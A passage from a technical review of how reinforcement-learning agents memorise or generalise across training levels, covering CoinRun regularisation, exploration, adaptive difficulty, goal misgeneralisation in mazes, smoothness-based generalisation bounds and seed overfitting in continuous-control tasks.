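Some failures had causes other than the representation. In Spanner, the agent collects spanners on its way along a corridor and uses them to tighten nuts at the end. It solved 68% of instances and failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training. The researchers suspect that it had too little practice with situations in which the goal can no longer be reached. A version that calculated the values exactly from a table solved every instance, but it works only for small problems.

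### Regularisation and randomness with 500 levels

Researchers who can't add training levels can try other ways to make memorisation less likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* tested several on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. The ordinary Impala agent solved 99% of those levels and 80% of new ones.

Four of the methods come from supervised learning. Two of them, a weight penalty and data augmentation with a version of Cutout, also appeared in the CoinRun comparison in the previous section. The other two are dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread in the current batch. All four reduced overfitting, though dropout did less than the weight penalty. Combining the weight penalty, data augmentation and batch normalisation helped only slightly more than using one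 of them, so they may all address much the same problem.

Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour worked better than any of these. In one version, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. In another, the agent earned a bonus for spreading its probabilities over several actions. The two gave similar improvements, but the researchers had little success combining them with the other methods. The agents with added randomness learned more slowly, so they trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others.

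This seems to conflict with the 2018 maze study, where sticky actions during training did little to prevent memorisation. Differences between the games may explain the conflict. A CoinRun agent always starts at the far left and runs to the far right, so without random actions it may see only a narrow strip of each level. An agent in an empty room visits most of the squares even without random actions. The CoinRun researchers also expect added randomness to help less in environments that already have plenty of it.

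For comparison, increasing the number of training levels from 500 to 2,000 without any of these methods raised the share of new CoinRun levels solved from 80% to 91%.

### Practising in more of each level

Two agents trained on the same number of levels can have very different experience. An agent that always takes the best route sees only a small part of each maze, and it may learn rules that do not hold in the rest of the maze.

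Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, illustrate memorisation with a cross-shaped gridworld that has the goal in the centre. In each of the four training levels, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background is a different colour. Suppose the agent starts at the top in the red level and at the bottom in the blue one. If it always goes straight to the centre, it moves only down when the background is red and only up when it is blue. It can earn full reward by responding to the colour alone, but it will then have no learned basis for choosing a move when the background is white.

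The agent can also move from the end of one arm to the next. If it visits all four ends in all four levels, it practises in 16 states instead of 4. Each colour now goes with every direction equally often, so colour no longer predicts the right move. Only the agent's position does, and it still does on a white background. The extra states are in parts of the original four levels that the best route never visits, so the agent needs no new levels.

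*Explore-Go* distinguishes tests by whether the agent could have reached their starting states during training. A neglected corner of a training maze is reachable, so exploring helps there. In a maze with different walls, every state is unreachable, however thoroughly the agent explores its training mazes. The white cross is an example of how exploration can help even in an unreachable state.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested the idea in Four Rooms, a gridworld in which the doorways, the goal and the starting square vary from level to level. They trained a DQN agent on some random moves from all over its training levels as well as its own experience. Its training score barely changed and its score on new levels improved slightly, but its Q-value estimates became less accurate. DQN learns the value of a move partly from its own estimate for the next state. If a random move leads to a state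 where the agent has never tried most of the actions, that estimate may be badly wrong, and the agent learns from the error.

The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration. The agent then tries to reach the goal from wherever it has ended up, so it sees more of the level and also learns what happens from there on. In Four Rooms, its value estimates were more accurate than those of the agent with random moves, and it did significantly better on new levels. The comparison does not prove that the better estimates caused the improvement. The researchers also report better test scores with PPO and other algorithms, including on simulated robot tasks, mostly where the aim is to reach a particular state.

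Ståhlberg and colleagues provide separate evidence for training agents on states from all over the environment. They picked a random state from a random instance, considered a single step, and then picked another state. Their agents generalised less well when they followed longer paths from each starting state, as agents do in most reinforcement learning.

Exploration cannot remove every association that helps an agent to memorise. In the cross, colour is linked to direction only because the agent visits so few states. At the junction in the previous section, however, the goal stays in the same arm throughout a level, so the wall pattern predicts the goal wherever the agent goes, and only more levels can weaken the link. The same is true of mazes with random reward signs, which agents in the 2018 study could still memorise with random starts.

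### Choosing levels as the agent learns

A generator can supply a new level for every episode, but some levels may be too hard to learn from. Justesen and colleagues used a generator with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, which their adaptive method starts at 0, raises by 0.01 after each win and lowers by 0.01 after each loss. The difficulty therefore tends to settle where the agent wins about half the time, unless it reaches the maximum first.

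They compared this with training at the maximum difficulty throughout. The table gives average scores on new generated levels of maximum difficulty.

| Game | Random play | Always maximum difficulty | Adaptive difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Zelda | 0.22 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Solarfox | −4.55 | 32.43 | 21.40 |
| Boulderdash | 3.71 | 8.32 | 4.86 |

In Frogs, where the player must cross roads and rivers, agents that started with the hardest levels never learned to win. Agents trained with the adaptive method, which started with easier levels, won 57% of the hard ones. In Boulderdash, the agents kept dying once boulders and enemies appeared, so the difficulty never rose above 0.2 and they had no practice on hard levels. The Solarfox figures come from only one run at maximum difficulty and three adaptive runs.

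All these agents played a new level in every episode, so the differences have little to do with memorising particular levels. They show that an agent can train on unlimited levels without seeing the kind it needs. The adaptive agents that won 57% of hard Frogs levels won none of the five designed by people. One of those five has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. In Zelda, agents that trained on unlimited generated levels of the hardest kind scored −0.29 on the fifth human-designed level, less than random play. Agents that trained on only four human-designed levels scored 1.91 on the same level.

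In the DRED experiments, agents trained on levels chosen to limit what they stored about those levels also learned less.

### New mazes, but the wrong object

An agent trained on many layouts can find its way through new ones and still go to the wrong place. This problem, called goal misgeneralisation, can look like memorisation if researchers see only a low score.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to find an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Every episode took place in a new 8 × 8 maze. Training lasted three million steps and each episode lasted at most 200, so each agent saw at least 15,000 mazes and had no opportunity to memorise them. Some agents then trained for another three million steps with a different goal object. In the test, the researchers put two objects in a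 maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

A red cross differs from other objects in both shape and colour, and the agent cannot tell from training which of the two matters. When it must choose between a blue cross and a red ring, it relies on whichever feature it has learned to value more. Shape generally had more influence than colour. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them.

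They also built a simple model of how such preferences form. In a reduced version, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its shape and colour. Training on a goal raises these values until their sum reaches a target T. If the goal's value is V before training, each of its features i gains

(T − V) × sᵢ² / (sum of s² over the goal's features)

where sᵢ is the salience of the feature, or how readily the network learns to value it. Suppose shapes have a salience of 2, colours have a salience of 1, T is 5 and all values start at zero. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 5 × 4/5 = 4 and "red" is worth 1. A blue cross then has a value of 4 and a red ring a value of 1. The model turns this difference into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), so the agent chooses the blue cross about 95% of the time, provided that it reaches one of the two.

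Now the agent trains on a black cross. Because "cross" is already worth 4, the goal needs only one more point. "Cross" gains 0.8 of that point and "black" gains 0.2, while "red" keeps its value of 1. The black cross is now worth 5.0 and the red cross 5.8, so the model predicts that the agent will still slightly prefer its old goal.

Brown and Young found that the values of earlier goals persisted after further training, and that when two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value a new feature less. They fitted their full model, which also lets training on one feature affect the value of others, only to agents with one training stage, and it predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. The experiments used a single type of network and one training run for each sequence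 of goals.

More mazes would not change these preferences if every maze contained only a red cross, and testing on held-out mazes from the same generator would not reveal the problem. The objects in the training mazes need to vary. For example, if some mazes also contained a blue cross that gave no reward, an agent that went there first would waste steps, so training would favour paying attention to colour.

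An agent that navigates well but chooses the wrong object may still have memorised its training mazes. The agent that had memorised random reward signs in 1,000 mazes could also find its way around, and it would collect the wrong objects in a new maze. Researchers can distinguish memorisation from a learned goal, such as seeking crosses, by returning agents to their training mazes and moving the objects. The agent with memorised rewards should lose its advantage, because it depends on recognising the arrangement, while an agent that has learned to seek crosses should still go to the cross.

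## What changes when states cannot be listed

The number of states in a maze task differs greatly between one level, a training set and everything a generator can produce. A computer can list all the states of one small maze, which makes it look easier to memorise than the continuous task of balancing a pole on a cart, but an agent rarely trains on a single maze.

### Counting states and layouts

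The empty BASIC room from the 2018 maze study has 81 squares. The agent can stand on any of them, and each of the four objects other than the key is either still there or gone, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A level therefore has at most 81 × 16 = 1,296 states before the agent takes the key and ends the episode, and 10,000 levels have at most about 13 million. In a billion training steps, an agent could visit each of these states about 77 times on average. The actual visits are much less even because a trained agent mostly keeps to its best routes, but it also mainly needs to have learned which actions to take on and around those routes.

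The generator can produce far more, because it can place five objects and the agent on six different squares in 81 × 80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76 ways, or about 2.3 × 10¹¹. An agent that played a new level in each of five million episodes would see roughly 0.002% of these arrangements. No agent could work through them all, even though the grid is small.

A finite training set makes memorisation possible in continuous state spaces as well as in grids. Zhang and colleagues point out in the maze study that an agent with finitely many levels in a discrete world will eventually meet the same levels again. A continuous-control task with ten training seeds has only ten starting states, so the agent will also meet exactly the same starting states again.

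Different levels of the grid share states, an advantage that the count does not reflect. Assuming that collected objects disappear, only the agent and the key remain in the picture once the agent has collected all four objects, which leaves 81 × 80 = 6,480 possible pictures. The 10,000 training levels contain up to 800,000 of these situations, so each picture can come up in more than 120 levels on average. An agent that has learned to reach the key from one picture can use the same moves in every other level where it appears. In a continuous task, a state from one level will almost never recur exactly in another.

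### Paths that merge and paths that separate

On an open grid, moving up and then right leads to the same square as moving right and then up. The roughly one million sequences of ten moves end on only 121 squares. An agent that strays from its route therefore often returns to a familiar square within a few moves, and what it has stored for that square still applies.

Once two trajectories in a continuous task diverge, they seldom reach the same state again. In their continuous-control study, Zhang and colleagues note that even with a single training seed, and so a single starting state, the number of states an agent could see grows as |A|ᵉ, where |A| is the number of actions and e is the length of the episode. Cartpole has two actions, so there are about a million possible action sequences after 20 steps. The formula assumes that every sequence leads to a different state.

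Real-valued states can still repeat exactly. Suppose a puck lies at rest on frictionless ice. A push to the right adds 1 to its velocity, a push to the left subtracts 1, and after each push the puck moves by its velocity. The sequence right, left, left, right brings it back to rest at its starting point, and so does left, right, right, left. Now let friction remove 10% of the velocity before each push. The first sequence leaves the puck 0.17 to the left of its starting point, and the second 0.17 to the right. The position is a real number in both cases, so the difference comes from the dynamics, meaning the rules that turn one state into the next. Most simulated robots have friction, and their joints affect one another in complicated ways, so exact returns are rare.

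In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) measured how often exact states recur in games. Their agent keeps a table of the highest total reward it has obtained after taking each action in each state, and usually picks the action with the highest entry. In five Atari games, the share of lookups that found an exact match ranged from 10% (Frostbite and River Raid) to 60% (Q\*bert). In three levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, the share was below 0.1%. Both environments were deterministic, but the Atari episodes began in one of only 30 states, while Labyrinth placed the agent at a random position and orientation. The starting conditions therefore contributed to the difference, along with the richer 3D scene.

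When the table has no exact match, the agent averages the entries for the nearest stored states, 11 of them in Atari and 50 in Labyrinth. In a Labyrinth level where it had to collect apples, the agent quickly learned to seek them out, although A3C later caught up and collected them more efficiently. An agent can therefore rely on stored experience even if it never sees the same state twice, provided that similar actions work in nearby states. This is the "soft" lookup table from the maze study, but here the agent has to rely on similar states at nearly every step.

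### When nearby states have similar values

A neural network also applies what it learns about one state to similar ones, though it has no explicit list of neighbours. It in effect interpolates, so its estimate for a new state will be good only if the true value changes little between that state and those it has learned from.

Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, worked out when this holds. They take a fixed policy and ask how fast two episodes that begin in nearby states can separate. Suppose the distance between them grows by at most a factor L per step, so that a starting distance d becomes at most Lᵗd after t steps. Suppose also that the reward changes by at most C times the distance. The difference in value is then at most

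Cd + γLCd + (γL)²Cd + … = Cd / (1 − γL), provided that γL is below 1

The value function is then Lipschitz continuous, which means that the values of two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. With L = 1.05 and γ = 0.9, the multiple is about 18C, so two states 0.001 apart differ in value by at most about 0.018C.

With γ = 0.99 the sum no longer converges, because the episodes separate faster than the discount shrinks their later rewards. Two episodes that start 0.001 apart can be a full unit apart after 142 steps, and rewards at that point still count for 0.99¹⁴², or 24%, of their face value. In this case Harder and Peitz prove a weaker limit, in which the difference in value is proportional to d^β with

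β = ln(1/γ) / ln L

Here β is about 0.21, so a stored state a thousand times closer reduces the possible error only about fourfold. With the same physics, interpolation can therefore be safe when mainly the next few rewards matter but unsafe when distant rewards matter too.

The extreme case is a chaotic system, such as one of Harder and Peitz's examples, where the state is a number x between 0 and 1, the next state is 4x(1 − x), and the reward is x. Sequences starting from 0.300 and 0.301 are almost equal for several steps, but after ten steps they have reached 0.04 and 0.62. If the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, the value function rises and falls at every scale and has no defined slope at any point.

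Robot simulators can show some of this behaviour. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which nearby episodes separate, and *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes it as typically positive in many continuous-control environments. According to a result cited in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interpolation becomes unsafe when the exponent exceeds −ln γ, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99, so a positive exponent alone is not enough. Past that threshold, a small change to the policy can also change total reward abruptly. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) links these abrupt changes to training failures and finds that the changes can occur even when the environment and the policy are deterministic.

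The policy also affects L. An uncontrolled pole falls faster the further it leans, so small differences between episodes grow. An agent that balances the pole pushes every small lean back towards upright, so nearby episodes converge. Learning to balance therefore makes interpolation safer, which is a reason to expect less overfitting in Cartpole than in tasks where the controlled system stays unstable.

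We can learn little about grids from these results. Harder and Peitz note that if the states form a list, one can set the distance between any two different states to 1. Their condition on separating episodes then holds automatically, but it gives no information about neighbours, because all states are equally far apart. Two squares on either side of a wall may touch in the picture but be 30 moves apart for the agent.

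In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), a table did better than DQN on the game's first level. According to the paper, this is because enemies, gaps and blocks differ from one column of the level to the next, so what the agent learns beside an enemy in column 100 is misleading a few columns away. DQN smoothed over these differences and learned a cautious average policy instead of the best action for each place. The agents played only one level, so the task rewarded memorising it.

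### Contact and sharp boundaries

Rewards can also jump in a continuous state space. Zhang and colleagues observe in the control study that the reward in most continuous tasks varies fairly smoothly, with only a few discontinuities, such as the edge of a goal area. If an agent throws a ball at a box, a throw that lands just inside the rim may earn full reward and one that lands just outside may earn none. A network trained on both will probably predict a partial reward for a throw that lands between them, even though no throw earns a partial reward.

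Contact causes a similar jump in the dynamics. A robot's foot can carry weight when it touches the floor, but not when it is one millimetre above it. Averaging actions can also be dangerous near obstacles. Suppose an agent has learned to steer left around a post when it approaches from slightly left of centre, and right when it approaches from slightly right. If it averages the two actions when it approaches from the centre, it goes straight into the post.

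Such errors occur only near the boundary, so examples on both sides of it are more useful than examples elsewhere. Methods that divide a continuous space into cells can therefore benefit from varying the cell size. The algorithm in *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) uses small cells in the important parts of the space and large ones elsewhere, and approaches the best policy faster than a method with cells of equal size. Smaller cells narrow the uncertain strip along a boundary but can't remove it.

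Randomness in the environment can remove the jump itself. Harder and Peitz prove that a little Gaussian noise at every step gives the value function a well-defined slope everywhere, as long as the reward is bounded and smooth. This holds even if the dynamics contain jumps, because the value of each state becomes an average over many slightly different outcomes. The slope can still be very steep if the noise is small. Informally, the same reasoning applies to the ball. If every throw has a random error, the chance of hitting the box changes gradually as the agent adjusts its aim.

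### A bound for smooth problems

Smoothness also leads to a limit on the generalisation gap. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* derives one for tasks in which a program can draw all the random numbers before the episode begins. If these numbers are ξ₀, ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, the episode unfolds as

s₀ = I(ξ₀)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, π(sₜ), ξₜ)

where I sets the starting state and T gives the next one. Changing the policy changes the episode but not the random numbers. Each list of numbers therefore plays the same part as a training example in supervised learning, and theorists can apply the standard results from that field.

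The paper assumes that the dynamics, the policy and the reward are all Lipschitz continuous. If two states differ by d, then one step later they differ by at most νd, with

ν = L₁ + L₂Lπ

L₁ measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one, Lπ how strongly the agent's action depends on the state, and L₂ how strongly the next state depends on the action. Lπ and L₂ are multiplied because an agent in a slightly different state also acts slightly differently, which in turn affects the next state.

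For n training episodes and a policy with m weights of limited size, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most on the order of

β√(m/n) + c√(ln(1/δ)/n)

where c is the range of possible total rewards. The factor β shows how much the total reward can change when the weights change, and it contains the sum

Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1), over the steps t = 0 to T of the episode

The limit tightens with more training episodes and loosens with more weights, longer episodes and less smooth dynamics. It depends heavily on whether ν is above or below 1. With T = 128 and no discount, the sum is about 2,200 for ν = 0.95, 8,300 for ν = 1 and 214,000 for ν = 1.05. Doubling the episode length multiplies the last figure by about 500.

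The bound is too loose to predict the gap of a real neural network. The smallest network in the paper's test of network size had 65,600 weights, so with the 128 training episodes used in its simulations, √(m/n) is 23 before multiplying by β. Increasing the number of weights to 1.1 million multiplied √m by four, but the average gap only doubled, from 0.20 to 0.42.

The simulations give modest support for the role of smoothness. In a task with linear dynamics, the gap fell from 0.55 to 0.47 between the least and most smooth policy settings, with most of the drop coming at the first increase in smoothness. The paper's table shows this decrease, but one sentence in its text gives the opposite direction for the setting that controls smoothness. Smoother dynamics had an even smaller effect.

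The theory also covers test conditions that differ from training. A change to the starting state enters the calculation once, while a change to the dynamics adds a new error at every step. In the simulations, the gap stayed within the range 0.48 to 0.66 even with large changes to the starting state. The smallest change to the dynamics produced a gap of 11, and the largest produced a gap of more than 73,000.

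This theorem doesn't apply to gridworlds. An agent in a grid moves a whole square or not at all, so a tiny change in its policy can send it to a different square and then along a different route. The mutual-information bound of Bertran and colleagues doesn't assume smoothness, so it can apply to gridworlds too. Continuous tasks therefore have a theoretical guarantee that grids lack, but only if their dynamics are smooth, and physical contact can make them non-smooth.

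### What the agent treats as the same state

The reparameterization paper also gives a simpler bound for a limited number of possible policies, and this one does cover grids. With |Π| policies, the gap is at most

c√( ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2n) )

with probability 1 − δ. A table with K rows and five possible actions can hold 5ᴷ policies. For 10,000 training levels and δ = 0.05, a table with 100 rows can have a gap of at most 9% of the reward range. With a row for each of the 13 million states in the BASIC training set, the limit is 32 times the whole range, so it rules out nothing. A small table is safe in this sense even if the world behind it has infinitely many states, because the agent treats most of them as the same.

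Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built such a table for a version of the children's game of hot and cold. The agent looks for a goal on an infinite grid. It never sees its position and learns only whether its last move brought it closer ("warm") or further away ("cold"). For each sequence of recent moves and responses, the table records how often each action was best. Mustakim and Lehnert filled the table using starting squares within three steps of the goal, then tested it from 10, 50 and 100 steps away.

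Keys with about four steps of history worked best. Shorter keys contained too little information about the direction of the goal. Longer keys increasingly identified the agent's exact position near the goal, so when the agent was far away, its history was often missing from the table and it had to move at random. Each step has 8 possible combinations of move and response, which gives 4,096 possible four-step keys and about 17 million eight-step keys. The number of mistakes grew with the distance to the goal, but not as a share of that distance.

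Their theory describes the same trade-off. If an agent distinguishes S abstract states and trains for T steps, the expected share of test visits to states it has never seen is

(S − 1)/(T + S − 1)

on the assumption that training and test visits follow two unrelated distributions, each drawn uniformly from all those possible. After 100,000 steps, this share is 4% for 4,096 states and over 99% for 17 million. Using fewer states reduces this error, but merging too many of them makes it impossible to represent the best policy.

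A second, clearer example is an agent in a corridor that sees a sign at the start pointing left or right to the goal, and nothing useful after that. A table that keeps only the sign leads the agent to the goal from any distance. A table that uses the whole history soon does no better than random moves, because long histories never came up in training. Even the table that keeps only the sign fails if training omits one of the signs, because an agent that has only seen "right" has not learned how to respond to "left".

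Mustakim and Lehnert filled their tables by going through all possible histories, with access to the agent's true position. Their results show that a lookup table can generalise if it has suitable keys, but not that an agent will find those keys by trial and error. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) provides some evidence from trained agents. It compares agents that learn which observations to keep in memory with agents that keep a fixed number of recent ones, in T-shaped mazes with corridors of varying length. When trained with PPO, the selective agents treated many more histories as the same and generalised much better to lengths outside the training range.

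An encoding can also make a grid behave like a continuous problem. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained agents in one room of a gridworld and tested them in other rooms without further training. The agents used Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, which both learn a world model that predicts the result of each action. In every room, the agent could turn, or move forward one square if nothing was in the way. Mesbah and Wu compared the model's one-step prediction error in a new room with its average error in the training room.

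The agents received one of three kinds of input. The first was their position in the whole world and the direction they faced. The second replaced the position with the distance to the nearest obstacle in front, behind and on each side. The third contained both. Prediction errors rose in the new rooms when agents received positions, especially where both coordinates lay outside the training range. The errors stayed much more stable when agents received distances, and the results with both were in between.

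The rooms differed in layout as well as location, so Mesbah and Wu also moved an exact copy of the training room 26 or 39 squares to the side. The errors of the position-based models still rose, although the walls and rules were unchanged. Training in one room could not have taught these models that absolute position was irrelevant. The room was only 13 squares wide on a scale that covered 156, so the models had to extrapolate from a small part of the scale to the rest.

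Distances suit this test particularly well because moving a room does not change them. Mesbah and Wu therefore treat the distance results as an optimistic reference. They also measured prediction error, not reward, and a model with larger errors might still choose good actions. Even so, the world was a grid throughout, and changing the input alone made the same rules easy or hard to carry over to a new room.

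When an environment has too many states to store, researchers can also make states recur by using a coarser encoding. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, an algorithm that groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive of the cells it has reached. It counts a state as new only if its cell is not yet in the archive. How often such an agent "returns" to a state therefore depends on the size of the cells.

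### Making the grid finer

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of discreteness would be to vary only the fineness of the grid within one task. No study seems to have done this and then tested agents on held-out levels. The closest experiment is in *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which divides the states and actions of an inverted pendulum into grids of three sizes. The coarsest has 400 states and 100 actions, and the finest has 10,000 states and 4,000 actions, so the table of Q-values grows from 40,000 entries to 40 million.

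The approximate rank of the table stayed low at all three sizes. For the coarsest grid it was 4, so every row is close to a mixture of four basic patterns. A finer grid adds many entries, but most repeat the same patterns at a higher resolution. An agent can therefore have much less to learn than the number of states suggests. This experiment calculated the values with a known model of the pendulum and had no separate test levels, so it doesn't show whether a finer grid would make a learning agent memorise less.

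A direct test could use the BASIC room with random reward signs. Researchers could divide each square into 100 smaller ones, enlarge the objects to match and let each move cover ten small squares, with small random variations so that the agent reaches the new positions. The room would have 100 times as many positions, but the agent would still have to store the signs of the same four objects in each level. If the number of levels determines how much it can memorise, its training reward should barely change. A large drop would suggest that exact repetition of states had helped it memorise.

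## Overfitting to starting conditions in continuous control

In many continuous-control tasks, the physics never changes and the seed sets only the starting conditions, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints or the position of a goal. An agent trained on one seed starts every episode in the same state, but it can then pass through an enormous number of others. That variety might prevent overfitting, or the agent might still learn behaviour that works only from that starting state.

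### Robots that could not get up

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to walk, hop and swim using linear policies, in which the torque at each joint is a weighted sum of the robot's joint positions, speeds and other readings. These policies did about as well as neural networks on most of six standard tasks, but they were brittle. The walking robot did well if it started upright and close to its normal stride, but after a small push it fell over and could not get up. The swimming robot could not turn when its heading changed.

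A linear policy has too few weights to store a separate action for each state, so a large memory can't explain the overfitting. The standard tasks started the robots in a very narrow range of positions and ended episodes early, which left little opportunity to practise recovering. Rajeswaran and colleagues then used a much wider range of starting positions, for example by beginning some episodes with the walker lying on the ground. The robots learned to get up, and they also coped better with pushes, which never occurred in training.

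In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), which used other simulated robots, a broader range of starting conditions slowed learning and lowered the reward, though the final policies were more robust.

### From one training seed to 100

In their 2018 continuous-control study, Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. For Cartpole and Acrobot, which have only a few possible actions, they used Double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. Acrobot is a double pendulum that starts hanging down. The agent applies torque only at the joint between the two links and must swing the free end above a given height. In both tasks, some agents received a few numbers describing the state and others received images.

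The researchers used PPO for two tasks with real-valued actions. In Reacher, a two-link arm has to reach a goal, and in Thrower, an arm has to throw a ball into a box. Each seed puts the goal or the box in a different place.

Agents that saw Cartpole as four numbers showed no overfitting, even with a single training seed, and neither did the Reacher agents. Acrobot agents showed a generalisation gap with few seeds but generalised well with about 10. Thrower agents overfitted with one or two seeds and generalised from five onwards. Cartpole agents that learned from images clearly overfitted.

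The next table lists average test scores. In Cartpole, the score is the number of steps the pole stays up. In the other tasks, scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Training seeds | Cartpole, numbers | Cartpole, pictures | Acrobot, numbers | Acrobot, pictures | Reacher | Thrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7 | 19.4 | −130.4 | −128.1 | −11.3 | −101.09 |
| 2 | 131.3 | 20.3 | −118.7 | −109.8 | −27.2 | −74.59 |
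| 5 | 105.7 | 22.5 | −95.0 | −87.2 | −13.8 | −52.77 |
| 10 | 145.5 | 16.4 | −100.6 | −96.8 | −11.8 | −53.67 |
| 100 | 122.4 | 21.7 | −107.5 | −83.6 | −11.4 | −49.68 |

In Thrower, increasing the number of training seeds from one to five gave 94% of the improvement gained by increasing it to 100. An agent trained on one seed always throws at a box in the same place, so it can earn full reward without using the box's position, but an agent trained on several seeds has to use the position to aim. Because nearby boxes need similar throws, an agent that has practised with five positions can interpolate to many others.

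Cartpole and Acrobot both start close to the same position every time, but only Acrobot produced a gap with numerical states. The earlier argument about stability may explain the difference, though the study did not test this. Balancing the pole brings episodes from different starts closer together, whereas a swinging double pendulum can turn a small difference at the start into a large one.

Zhang and colleagues also built a harder task, ThrowerMulti, with five boxes in random places. The state includes a number that identifies the correct box, and a ball in any other box earns no reward. Agents trained on 100 seeds still overfitted. They had to learn to use the position of the correct box and ignore the other four, but each box was correct in only about 20 seeds. With a single seed, the agent first learned a simple throw that slightly improved its test score, but the score fell as the agent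 fitted its one training case.

### What "no gap" can hide

Scores did not always rise with more seeds. Reacher agents did much worse with two seeds than with one, and Cartpole agents did better with 10 than with 100. Each figure is an average over five runs with no measure of spread, so one bad run can change it a lot. For instance, four Reacher runs at −11 and one at −92 would give the average of −27.2.

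Keshari's advice to compare agents with random play is also useful in Cartpole, where random pushes keep the pole up for about 20 steps. By that standard, agents that learned from pictures had no measurable skill on new starts, whether they trained on one seed or on 100. The agents that received four numbers did much better than chance, so the absence of a gap for them reflects a skill that carried over.

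The Reacher result is harder to interpret. In the standard version of the task, the agent's distance from the goal is subtracted from its score at each of 50 steps. By a rough calculation, an arm that never moves would score about −12. If the study used the same settings, agents that scored −11 had learned little that was useful on new goals, even with 100 seeds. The noise test also suggests this. The researchers added random errors with a variance of 1 to every number the agent saw. These errors were typically several times the length of the standard arm, yet the scores of agents with 100 seeds fell only from −11.4 to −14.3. Agents that relied heavily on seeing the goal should have lost more.

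### Random rewards in bins

To test for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues divided the state space into bins and randomised the reward in each. The bins cover only one coordinate, such as the angle of the pole in Cartpole or the first number of the state in Thrower, and the main experiments used three. For seed i and bin b,

reward = βᵢᵦ × ordinary reward, with probability p

reward = ordinary reward, with probability 1 − p

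where βᵢᵦ is a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed has its own multipliers, which stay the same whenever the agent plays that seed.

In both Cartpole and Thrower, agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards, while agents trained on 100 seeds learned the ordinary reward signal instead. In Cartpole, the agents with 100 seeds continued to do so until p reached 1, when their performance collapsed.

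Learning the rewards of a single seed is weak evidence of memorisation. There are only three multipliers, and they apply in every episode, so the agent learns a different reward function without having to recognise which seed it is playing. In the mazes with random signs, by contrast, agents had to link each of many arrangements to its own rewards.

With 100 seeds there are at most 300 multipliers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network lacked the capacity to memorise them, but even a conservative reading of their description gives it about 260,000 weights, and the maze agents memorised about 4,000 signs. A lack of information seems a more likely cause in Cartpole. A maze's walls and remaining objects stay in view and identify the level, whereas in Cartpole only the first few states contain much information about the seed. Once the agent has steadied the pole, episodes from different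 seeds look alike, so an agent that sees only the current state can't tell which multipliers apply.

Such an agent can respond only to the average reward over all seeds. In each bin, the average multiplier is about

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

At p = 0.5 the agent still earns about half the usual reward for each step the pole stays up, so it learns to balance as before. At p = 1 the average over 100 seeds is typically within 0.06 of zero, which leaves the agent almost nothing to learn from. These predictions match the reported results without assuming anything about the network's capacity.

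Zhang and colleagues also point out that Cartpole's ordinary reward is 1 for each step, so an agent that seeks any positive reward will keep the pole up. If the multiplier for an upright pole is 0.3, the best behaviour is the same as with the ordinary reward, but if it is −0.3, the agent does best to let the pole fall at once. The researchers scored the agents with the ordinary reward, so they could not distinguish an agent that had fitted a positive random reward from one that had ignored the randomness.

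Thrower is a better test because the position of the box stays in the state throughout the episode and could identify the seed. Agents trained on 100 seeds still concentrated on the ordinary reward. They may have had too little training to memorise, at most 100 million steps compared with up to a billion in the mazes. The two random-reward experiments therefore don't show that continuous states are harder to memorise than grids.

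### Masked pictures

Agents in the same study did memorise large numbers of training cases when each case was a picture. The agent starts in the centre of a hidden image and can move in four directions, uncovering a small square around it at each step. It also guesses what the image shows. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the agent fails if it does not guess correctly within 100 steps. The images come from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

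Agents trained on 10,000 images still showed a generalisation gap, which was larger than that of a baseline that received the whole image. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the many partly covered versions of each image. Poor strategy may also have contributed. An agent that tried the ten possible digits one by one would always earn the reward, so agents that failed must have repeated wrong guesses, as the DQN agent did in the clothing game of Ghosh and colleagues.

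When the researchers gave the training digits random labels, agents memorised all 10,000 perfectly. This took a larger network, ResNet-18, so capacity did matter here. But a picture, unlike Cartpole, also gives the agent a lasting clue to which training case it is in. Both this clue and the agent's movement in four directions make the task closer to a maze than to robot control.

### Wider starts, noise and a learned model

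Zhang and colleagues also tested Thrower agents under conditions outside their training. In one test they multiplied the starting state by up to 100, and in another they added random noise to every number the agent observed.

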